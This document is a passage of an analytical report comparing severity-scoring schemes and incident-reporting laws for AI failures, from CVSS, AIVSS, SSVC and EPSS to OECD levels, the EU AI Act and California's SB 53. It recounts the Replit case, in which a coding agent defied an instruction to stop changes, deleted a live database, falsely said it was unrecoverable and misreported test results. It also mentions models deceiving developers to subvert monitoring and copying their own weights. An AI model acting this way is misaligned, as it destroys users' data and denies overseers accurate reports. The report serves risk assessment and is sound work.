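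Another scorer could reasonably give full marks for tools, unpredictability, opacity and memory, which would bring the total to 7.0 and the score to 9.1, or Critical. The score would also be 9.1 if the scorer kept the original feature values but treated the documents as a separate system and recorded a second High loss of confidentiality for them. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal and to act on differences between bands, so these disagreements would change how urgently a company responded.

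The instructions are also somewhat unclear about what to rate. The rubric describes what the agent can do, but in OWASP's worked examples, a feature that plays no part in the attack often scores 0. One example, a compromised software library, scores 0 for natural language because the attack is in code, even though the agent might otherwise run entirely on natural language.

### Powerful agents and harmful outcomes

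The ten features measure how powerful or unpredictable an agent is, but not how badly it could hurt anyone. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the database of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal company data. In another, malware makes a water treatment agent shut down a city's water supply. Both agents have a feature total of 7.5, so their final scores of 8.9 and 9.2 differ only because of CVSS.

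Case B, the jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks, shows the same gap. If the scorer records no loss in CVSS, the AIVSS score depends only on the agent's features and the maturity of the exploit. A simple chatbot with a feature total of 2.0 would score 1.9, and an agent with every feature would score 9.7. If the scorer rates the agent rather than the attack, a jailbreak that only made this agent write a rude poem would also score 9.7. The current version of AIVSS therefore no longer lets a low rating cancel out a high one, but it combines assets with the agent's capabilities, not with harm.

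The formula also narrows the range of scores. The CVSS scores in OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands from Low to Critical. After the formula accounts for the features, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP chose these examples to represent the core risks of agents, so high scores aren't surprising, but a team that received ten such reports would have little basis for deciding which to handle first.

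AIVSS is better at showing what kind of repair to make. In one example, an attack that gradually changes an assistant's goals scores only 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. OWASP explains that such a large increase means the company should restrict the agent, perhaps by limiting its memory or autonomy, because fixing the technical flaw alone would do little. Readers need both scores to see the increase. The intermediate version of AIVSS reported them together, but the current version makes recording the components optional.

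### Adding points for impact and ease

Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring*, the method behind a commercial tool for testing language model applications, adds points for four factors. A flaw gets up to 4 points for impact, up to 4 for how often the attack succeeds, up to 1.5 for how easily a person could carry it out, and up to 0.5 if the attack is simple. Impact therefore accounts for 40% of the maximum score.

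When a score adds points for ease of attack to points for harm, an easy, reliable attack with a minor impact can outrank one with a critical impact. A content quality problem that anyone can trigger every time scores 1 + 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7.0, which is High. A critical flaw that succeeds in 1% of attempts, and only with automated tools, scores about 5.5, which is Medium.

Two people who run the same tests should get similar scores, because software measures the success rate and the formula is fixed. The labels are less consistent. Promptfoo labels its example of biased hiring recommendations High, but the example's score of 5.65 falls in the Medium band.

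Promptfoo calculates the score for a whole system by starting with the score of its most severe flaw, then adding 0.5 for each further critical flaw and 0.25 for each further high-severity one. Unlike an average, this method doesn't let a large number of minor findings dilute a critical one.

### Keeping two scores, or taking the higher

A company can report the numbers side by side instead of combining them. *SkillVetBench* (2026) does this for skills, which are add-ons that give AI agents new instructions or abilities. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of risk, and these ratings appear next to a CVSS 4.0 score. Skills that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of only 1.84, yet the model rated them suspicious. *SkillVetBench* attributes the difference to instructions that could lead an agent to send data out, which CVSS doesn't capture well.

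This is evidence that the second set of ratings adds information, but not that the ratings are right. Even skills with no security issue averaged 1.00 out of 3 on one dimension, so a reader can't treat every rating above zero as a warning.

Taking the higher of two ratings gives a company one number to sort by, but it only works if the levels on both scales mean roughly the same thing. *LLM in the Middle* rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating method, which is separate from AIVSS. The ratings sometimes differed, and OWASP's was usually higher when they did. A company that always took the higher rating would therefore usually have ended up with OWASP's.

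A lab could reduce this problem by first agreeing on reference cases, such as a data leak and a jailbreak that it considers equally urgent. It could then sort reports by the higher of their two ratings and keep both ratings in the record. A report rated 9 for assets and 0 for harm would go to the security team, and one with the reverse ratings would go to the team responsible for the model's safeguards.

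### Bounty platforms' tables

Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, publishes a Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy that gives each type of flaw a default priority, from P1 for the most urgent to P5 for the least. The taxonomy includes categories for AI applications, such as prompt injection. Two scorers who agree on the type of flaw will start from the same priority. But a default for a whole category can't reflect what a particular attack achieved, so someone has to adjust it for the worst and mildest cases.

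Barlow explains that Intigriti keeps CVSS for security findings and designs a separate table with each customer for safety findings. Severity in that table depends on the type of harm, who is affected, how exposed they are and what the customer considers the worst case. A bank and an entertainment company could therefore give the same flaw different severity levels. Barlow also says companies should pay according to how severe and repeatable the outcome is, so a simple jailbreak could earn more than a clever one.

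This prevents a severe safety finding from getting a low CVSS score, and the choice of table suggests which team should respond. Scorers within one company could agree fairly well if the table contained clear examples, but scorers at different companies would often disagree because each table reflects its owner's priorities.

Those priorities may not include harm to third parties. Barlow describes Intigriti's table as reflecting what a finding would have cost the customer. In case B, the attacker's targets suffer most of the harm, so the table would need a row for harm to third parties. Bugcrowd, like Intigriti, sells bounty programs that use its own method, so its preference isn't independent evidence either.

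### A decision tree instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with CISA, gives an action instead of a score. The user reaches the action by following a decision tree of a few questions, each with two or three possible answers.

CISA's version covers whether attackers have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the software. The user also rates how much essential services depend on the affected system and how badly an attack could hurt the public, and combines these two answers into a rating of low, medium or high. The tree leads to one of four outcomes:

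- Track: repair the flaw on the normal schedule.
- Track*: do the same, but watch closely for changes.
- Attend: involve supervisors and repair it sooner than usual.
- Act: involve senior leaders and repair it as soon as possible.

For case B, suppose the jailbreak is public and a simple program can send the prompts, so an attacker can automate the attack. The degree of control is harder to judge, because the attacker controls what the model writes but not the lab's servers. The table gives the outcomes for both possible judgments.

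| Use so far | Medium impact on services and the public | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| The technique is public, with no known attacks | Track if control is partial, Track* if total | Attend |
| Attackers have used it | Attend if control is partial, Act if total | Act |

If the impact is high, the awkward question about control makes no difference. A scorer who sees no damage to the lab's own systems can still reach Act, because no calculation lets that offset the harm to the public. Scorers should also agree more easily because there are few possible answers, although they could still disagree about whether the impact is medium or high.

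The tree has no question about uplift. A jailbreak that repeats a public tutorial for attacking hospitals could get the same answers as one that provides a new method, unless the scorer counts only the harm the jailbreak adds. A lab would therefore still need a baseline like the one in CJS. The outcome also indicates how senior the people involved should be, but not whether they should repair software or retrain a model. SSVC partly addresses this with separate trees for software suppliers, software users and the organizations that coordinate repairs.

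OWASP's AIVSS team is drafting SSVC trees for agents, which it intends people to use with AIVSS scores. A separate online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already combines the two approaches by sorting. It sorts flaws first by whether an assessor has confirmed an AI risk factor, then by CVSS severity level, which it treats as a rank without doing arithmetic on it. A Low flaw with a confirmed factor therefore ranks above a Critical flaw in a system that nobody has assessed. The tool also removes anything with a CVSS severity of None, so case B, which scored 0.0, would not appear on the list.

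## Rating failures that have no attacker

Most of the scales described so far rate attacks. CJS rates what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and half of the CVSS base metrics describe how an attack works. In case D, an agent deletes a production database during routine work, so there is no attack to rate. Governments and researchers who track accidents instead use incident schemes, which grade events mainly by the harm they cause.

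### Two accidents

A well-known example of case D happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran commands that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent's messages then stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced changes to the product.

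A chatbot can also do serious harm without damaging any system. In 2025, three doctors described a case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in the hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

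### Scoring an accident as an attack

CVSS can describe the damage in the Replit case. Deleting the records causes High losses of integrity and availability, which gives an impact of 5.18 in version 3.1. The metrics for the attack are harder to score. Privileges Required, for example, has no correct value when there is no attacker. One scorer could choose None because nobody attacked, which gives a base score of 9.1, or Critical. Another could treat the agent as the attacker and choose High because it had powerful access to the database, which lowers the score to 6.5, or Medium.

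CVSS lowers the score of an attack that requires high privileges because few attackers have them. In an accident, the agent already has its privileges, and the more it has, the more it can destroy. If raters count those privileges as the privileges required, a company could lower the CVSS score of its agent's mistakes by giving the agent more access.

Attack Complexity is also hard to apply. If the agent makes this mistake only rarely, a scorer might rate the complexity High, which would lower the score from 6.5 to 5.9, even though a rare error can happen every day in a widely used product.

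CVSS gives the bromide case a score of 0.0, because ChatGPT leaked no data, altered no records and stayed online.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar limitation. Since September 11, 2026, it has required makers of digital products to report certain security problems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a vulnerability must be reported only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Companies must also report severe incidents that weaken a product's ability to protect data. An agent that deletes a database might count as such an incident, but a chatbot that gives dangerous dietary advice would not.

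### The OECD's levels of harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents in a way that applies whether or not there was an attacker. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out five levels, based on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

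| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | An agent tries to delete a company's database but lacks permission |
| Serious hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | An agent tries to delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records but lacks permission |
| Incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights | An agent deletes a company's database, and the company restores it the next day |
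| Serious incident | Death, or a serious form of the harms above; a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible | A man spends three weeks in the hospital after following a chatbot's advice |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | An agent's error cuts off a region's electricity for weeks |

The definitions are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial losses and damage to an organization's reputation count as harm to property. So although the OECD's scheme is harm-based, it includes many losses that an asset-based scale would also record. Perset and Aranda leave the definition of "serious" to each jurisdiction.

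The OECD followed these definitions with a standard form for reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The mandatory fields include the severity level, the type of harm and how the AI system was involved, for example as a direct cause or through human error. The numbers of deaths and injuries are optional, so an incident that put one person in hospital and another that killed 40 could both be reported as a "serious incident" with nothing to show the difference.

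The form's severity field also uses one list (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster) to record both how bad the harm is and whether it has happened. Perset and Aranda list these separately among the dimensions of harm. Someone who read the five levels in order of severity would rank a failed attempt to delete a hospital's only patient records below a deletion that a company reversed overnight.

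### Serious incidents in EU law

The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to a definition very close to the OECD's. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

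Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to judge whether an incident is serious. Harm to health can qualify if it puts someone in the hospital. A disruption can count as irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably reconstruct.

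The test for property is harder to apply to data. Under this test, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The cost of the damage isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A database that a company compiled itself has no purchase price, so a scorer would have to rely on the other factors in the guidance, such as whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods.

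The guidance defines causation broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the system has indirectly caused the patient's harm. But it excludes harm that results from users' own unexpected errors. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in the bromide case, where the man acted on a chatbot's answer but may have misunderstood it.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55 of the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. The code sets a deadline for reporting each kind of event, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

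### The rules in force in December 2026

The code matters more than Article 73 for now, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their designs change significantly.

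The regulation doesn't explicitly postpone Article 73. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that duties the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their original dates, which for Article 73 was August 2, 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too. The bank's reading seems better in practice. The bank also lists the Commission's guidance as still a draft.

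Article 55 has applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the code, and since August 2, 2026 its AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

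### Laws that mix assets and harms

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law mostly limits such risks to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
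- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

The first kind involves the theft of an asset, the model's weights, but the theft becomes reportable only after someone is hurt. If a criminal group stole a model and had not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. The fourth kind requires neither an injury nor a lost asset. It is closer to a warning about what the model might do later than to an accident.

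The EU code treats stolen weights differently, as a comparison of the deadlines shows.

| Event | Article 73, for high-risk systems | EU code, for the most advanced models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | Not listed |
| Theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days | 15 days, if it results in death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from tampering with or theft of weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk |
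| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days for injuries with the same causes, or for catastrophic damage |
| Deception of the developer by its model | Not listed | Not listed | 15 days, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under the code, theft of weights is a "serious cybersecurity breach" even if nobody is hurt. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, since it also covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. It may not cover case C, where an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers without taking anything from storage.

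The code gives developers less time to report stolen weights than to report a death, probably because an early warning would help more, not because the Commission considers the theft more severe. A regulator who hears quickly about stolen weights or a failing power grid may be able to limit the damage, whereas a death has already happened. A lab that used the deadlines as a severity scale would therefore get the order wrong.

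### Severity in incident databases

Researchers record far more events than the law requires companies to report. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems, including the Replit deletion. Its basic entries describe what happened and who was affected, but readers have to rely on classifications that others have added to judge severity.

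One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's first classification for the database rated severity from negligible to critical, and each level could include harm that had nearly happened. Its later harm framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It records whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred or was a more distant possibility. Perset and colleagues count 70 fields in this framework.

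MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate entries from the same database. It rates different kinds of harm separately, so financial loss and physical injury aren't combined into one number. This should suit case D, because deleting a company's database can cost it a lot of money without injuring anyone. However, the ratings can be no better than the news stories the model works from.

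The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds events in news reports. Its severity field mostly concerns physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. None of these fits the Replit deletion, which caused actual harm but injured nobody. Searching the monitor for the most severe events would therefore favor accidents that injure people over those that destroy data.

### Rating case D

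The rating of case D depends on what the agent deletes and whether anyone can restore it. The table shows how three schemes rate four versions of the case, assuming that the EU code and SB 53 cover the developer of the agent's model.

| What happens | OECD level | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete a company's database but lacks permission | Hazard | No report | No report |
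| The agent deletes the database, and the company restores it, as in the Replit case | Incident | No report | No report |
| The agent permanently deletes a hospital's patient records | Serious incident | Report within 2 days | No report |
| The same deletion leads to a patient's death | Serious incident | Report within 2 days | Report within 15 days, if it counts as a loss of control |

The Replit deletion is an OECD incident because Lemkin lost time and the use of the data, which are financial harms. It isn't a serious incident because the data was recovered. It probably wouldn't be reportable under Article 73 either, even after the rules for high-risk systems take effect, because a general coding tool isn't normally a high-risk system.

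The EU result for the hospital relies on the Commission's draft guidance on irreversible disruption. The guidance is for high-risk systems, but the code uses the same phrase, so a developer would be wise to interpret the phrase the same way in both. SB 53 is harder to apply because it doesn't define loss of control, and lawyers could argue about whether the term covers an agent that ignores an instruction to stop making changes.

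SB 53's deception provision doesn't cover the Replit case either. Lemkin reported that the agent had also fabricated data and misreported test results. But these false statements misled a customer rather than the model's developer, and they didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

The Replit case also shows that the first rating may need correcting. Anyone who had relied on the agent's messages would have recorded a permanent loss. Under the Commission's guidance, providers who don't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should submit an initial report within two days. A scorer should likewise mark a severity level provisional until someone has tried to restore the data.

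### Near misses

The first two versions of case D could have the same cause as the last two. In each, the agent issues a destructive command that nobody wanted. The versions differ in the agent's permissions, the company's backups and the importance of the data. A scheme that rates only the harm done will therefore give a dangerous fault a low rating whenever the people affected are lucky.

Suppose an agent sometimes deletes the wrong database, and 95% of its users have working backups. After ten deletions, there is about a 60% chance that every affected user has recovered their data. The developer could then have ten reports of minor incidents and no reports of serious ones, even though one in 20 future deletions will be permanent. If the developer ranked these reports only by the harm done, the fault could stay near the bottom of the list until a user permanently lost a database.

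Harm-based ratings can also mislead in the other direction. A mistake may do great damage because of a combination of circumstances that is unlikely to recur. Its severity is still high, but the developer may learn less about future accidents from it than from ten harmless deletions.

Some reporting systems count near misses, but legal duties to report them are limited. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so the OECD's form can include them. The European Commission's code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers who sign the code must include relevant near-miss data when they report a serious incident, though they can leave it out of the first report. They don't have to report a near miss on its own. Until a serious incident happens, regulators may therefore hear nothing about near misses that could have warned them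 of it.

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators of essential services to report a cybersecurity incident that is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it hasn't yet done so. Under the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, the disruption must have occurred. SB 53 comes closest to requiring reports of near misses involving AI models, but only for the kind of deception it describes.

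Other industries have long experience with this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. One concerns how far a risk has materialized, and another concerns who receives the reports. In US aviation, pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. They might be less willing to admit a mistake to the agency that can suspend their licenses. AI developers may be similarly reluctant to describe near misses to an office that can fine them.

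The main objection to rating potential harm is that almost any error could lead to a disaster under some circumstances. If a coding agent deletes a hobbyist's recipe collection, a scorer could imagine the same agent deleting a hospital's records and call the event a serious hazard. Reports rated this way would soon all have similar scores. Potential harm is also harder to verify than a list of deleted records or a hospital bill.

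A scorer can limit the speculation by considering only existing deployments of the agent, with their actual permissions and backups. The record could then contain two ratings, one for the harm done and one for the worst harm the same fault could plausibly do in those deployments. The Replit deletion would be an incident on the first rating. On the second, it would be a serious incident if other customers were using the agent with important records they couldn't restore, which the developer could check by finding out how many of them had working backups.

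## Testing whether severity scores are reliable and valid

A severity scale is reliable if different scorers give the same report the same score, and if one scorer gives it the same score on different days. It is valid if the score tracks what the scale is meant to measure. If scorers had to rate every report 5 out of 10, the scale would be perfectly reliable but would measure nothing. An unreliable scale can't be very valid, because if one scorer rates a jailbreak Low and another rates it Critical, at least one of them is wrong.

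Researchers test reliability by having several people score the same reports and calculating how far their agreement exceeds chance. Validity is harder to test because it requires independent evidence of severity. Researchers can compare the scores with later events, experts' judgments or experimental results.

### How consistently people apply CVSS

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users each score four of eight real vulnerabilities with version 3.1. They focused on the Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope metrics.

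Participants agreed least about Scope. For each of the five vulnerabilities used to test it, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the answers look random. Every value for Scope was below 0.1. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about Scope, "you get 10 coin tosses". Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database also disagreed about the scope of EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot. Version 4.0 dropped the metric, but scorers still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

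Participants had trouble scoring User Interaction for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" form, the victim has to click on a malicious link, and 76% of participants correctly chose Required. In the "stored" form, the code is already on a page that the victim visits anyway. Only 58% chose Required for this form, and agreement was almost zero. FIRST also scores the stored form as Required in its published examples, because the victim still has to open the page. This supports the stricter reading of EchoLeak, under which it also required user interaction.

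Participants were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of this group changed at least one severity rating. Depending on the vulnerability, 34% to 56% changed their rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them.

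These figures probably overstate the usual level of disagreement. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and vulnerabilities that experts had described as difficult. Participants worked alone in the study, but 55% said coworkers always or often review their scores. Still, the vulnerabilities were common types, and if experienced scorers can't agree on them, a score for a new kind of AI failure deserves less trust.

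### Language models as scorers

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that established scales gave similar scores to very different attacks on language models, but language models also did the scoring. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model copying. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rated each attack with four systems: CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's general risk rating and DREAD, an older scheme that rates five factors such as damage and reproducibility. The researchers averaged the three models' ratings and checked the reasoning behind them.

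Many of the factors hardly varied. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. A proof of concept existed for 53, so the SSVC question about exploitation barely distinguished between them. Most of the DREAD ratings for damage were 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. Among the CVSS metrics, only Attack Complexity varied much. But the total scores varied more than this suggests, and included both 5.3 (Medium) and 9.3 (Critical).

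Low variation in scores is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, which the study did not measure independently. The choice of scorers is another weakness. GPT-4o at first gave two jailbreaks identical ratings, then changed several of them when the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, so the amount of variation depended partly on the prompt. Llama 3.2 misinterpreted the User Interaction metric until the researchers explained it. Perplexity AI rated the loss of confidentiality from the same jailbreaks differently under CVSS and OWASP's method. The study also contains arithmetic errors. For example, one jailbreak has a printed CVSS score of 5.4, but its metric values give 3.7.

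The researchers checked their method on nine software vulnerabilities that already had human scores. The models' CVSS values matched the human scores completely for seven, but their SSVC values matched for only one. The models could have done better on CVSS because they had memorized published scores, or because SSVC requires more judgment. Either way, good results on famous vulnerabilities don't show that a model can score a new jailbreak.

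The ratings for model copying (case C) also show how much scores depend on the scorer's assumptions. All eight attacks received 6.8 or 8.6 because the models that scored them assumed that the attacker needed no privileges and that the scope changed. With an ordinary account and unchanged scope, the score was 5.3. The study is therefore weak additional evidence that CVSS misses the harm of jailbreaks. The best argument is still that no CVSS metric measures what the attacker gains.

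### Predicting which flaws attackers will exploit

Researchers have tested CVSS more stringently by comparing its scores with real attacks. They usually compare CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs. EPSS estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine learning model updates the estimate daily using data such as the flaw's description, published exploit code and observed attacks.

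Comparing EPSS with CVSS tests a common use of CVSS, which is choosing what to repair first. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 59% of participants said they used CVSS that way. EPSS's better results at forecasting likelihood don't show that CVSS is a bad measure of severity.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) introduced the forecast and compared it with CVSS on coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a company would repair by following the score, and efficiency, the share of its repairs that go to exploited flaws. A company that repaired every flaw in the sample with a CVSS score of at least 9 would have fixed 813 flaws and covered a quarter of the exploited ones. With EPSS, it could have reached the same coverage by fixing 181.

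The advantage was larger in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on version 3 of EPSS. The flaws that CVSS rates High or Critical made up 58.1% of all published flaws and included 82.1% of the exploited ones. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to repair would have covered the same share of exploited flaws by repairing 7.3% of published flaws. Both papers come from developers of EPSS, so later tests by other researchers are useful.

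Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, judged EPSS much less favourably. Of the 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no EPSS score before then. Attackers had exploited 13 of 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. CVSS gave 12 of those a score of at least 7, while EPSS gave nine of them less than 0.1 and had not scored three.

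These results conflict less than they seem to. A forecast of 0.1 is accurate if attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws with that score, so a single attack doesn't prove it wrong. EPSS can also rank flaws well even if nearly all its scores are low. In the 2023 comparison, the cutoff for version 2 was only 0.037. The CVSS result is also less impressive than it looks because CVSS placed more than half of the 600 flaws in its top three score ranges.

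Timing is a more serious problem for EPSS. Since the model uses observed attacks as an input, a high score may partly reflect exploitation that has already begun. Koscinski and colleagues reduced this advantage by ignoring scores issued after CISA listed a vulnerability. The missing scores also matter, because companies can't act on a forecast before it is available.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, made a fairer comparison. They assumed that an organization could examine only 5% of new flaws, and counted how many known exploited flaws would fall in that 5% under each score. The table compares their results with those from 2023.

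| Comparison | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws that CVSS caught | Exploited flaws that EPSS caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* | All those with a CVSS score of at least 9.1, or about as many chosen by EPSS | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 | The top 5% | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, first quarter | The top 5% | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

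Choosing 5% of the flaws at random would catch about two of the 40. CVSS did somewhat better than chance in 2025, and EPSS did about eight times as well as it but still missed most of the exploited flaws. The first-quarter result is too small to favor either score.

The CVSS results also depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. Of the 1,919 places to fill in 2025, 1,678 went to flaws chosen from a larger group that all scored exactly 9.8. Different choices could have raised the number of exploited flaws caught from five to at most nine, but EPSS would still have caught more. In the first quarter, different choices could have reversed the order of the two systems. A company that sorts its flaws by CVSS alone may in effect be choosing at random among its most urgent ones.

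Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015, and found that the systems disagreed a great deal. EPSS scores for substation equipment were very low, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of making money from attacks on it. EPSS could therefore underestimate the risk of attack by a hostile government, which may not care about money. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns one of the four systems, but this point about EPSS doesn't depend on that system.

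Low monthly probabilities also add up over time. Hellsten and colleagues calculate yearly probabilities by assuming that the EPSS score stays constant, so a 1% chance over 30 days becomes about 11.5% over a year. The assumption is crude because EPSS scores change often, but a flaw that a utility can't repair for years shouldn't be ranked by a 30-day forecast.

None of this directly tests scores for jailbreaks. EPSS covers flaws with CVE identifiers, which most jailbreaks don't have. A lab could run a similar test on CJS by scoring each jailbreak and then counting attempts to use it in the lab's own logs, because ease of weaponization and discoverability should both predict how many people use a technique. The lab would have to account for its own response, because a jailbreak that it rates Critical and blocks the same day may never be used successfully. If so, a simple comparison would make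 an accurate rating look wrong.

### Agreement about harmful outputs

*SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a language model system that grades jailbreaks by harm. Most earlier methods only decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. The system first sorts each request and response into one of 14 scenarios, such as violent crime or hate speech. If it judges the response to be a jailbreak, it rates up to four factors from 0 to 5: how accurate the content is, how specific it is, how bad the consequences could be and how many people they could affect. It then adds the ratings, using weights that differ by scenario. Ten experts ranked the factors by importance to help set those weights.

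The variation by scenario makes sense. Instructions for committing a crime may not work if they are factually wrong, but factual accuracy has little to do with the harm of a racial insult. The system also accounts for location, since advice on setting up a cryptocurrency exchange may be acceptable in Japan but break the rules in mainland China.

Five security experts rated the harm of responses using the same criteria. The system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with theirs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In a further test, the researchers invented a scenario in which a company's chatbot must not disparage the company's products. The correlation was 0.84, which is still high but suggests that agreement may fall when a team adds its own categories.

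This is good evidence that a model can apply a detailed rubric much as experts do, but much weaker evidence that the rubric measures harm, because the experts and the model followed the same rules. For violent crime, for example, the top severity rating covers both a single death and mass casualties, so two scorers could agree perfectly by giving both cases a 5, even though one is far worse.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how well the five experts agreed with each other, and a model can match the average of several people who disagree widely. If a typical expert's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the other experts' average, the model would be almost as good as another expert. If the correlation were 0.6, the model would be matching an average that no individual expert reliably matches, and a lab with only one scorer should expect much less consistent results.

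Their comparison of models also shows how an average can mix severity with likelihood. The average harm score was 0.502 for GPT-4o and 0.033 for Claude 3.5, but these averages count every failed jailbreak as zero. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 1.9% on Claude 3.5. Dividing each average by its success rate gives a harm score per successful jailbreak of about 3.3 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for Claude 3.5. So most of the fifteenfold gap came from how often the attacks worked, since successful ones scored only about twice as high on GPT-4o.

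### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

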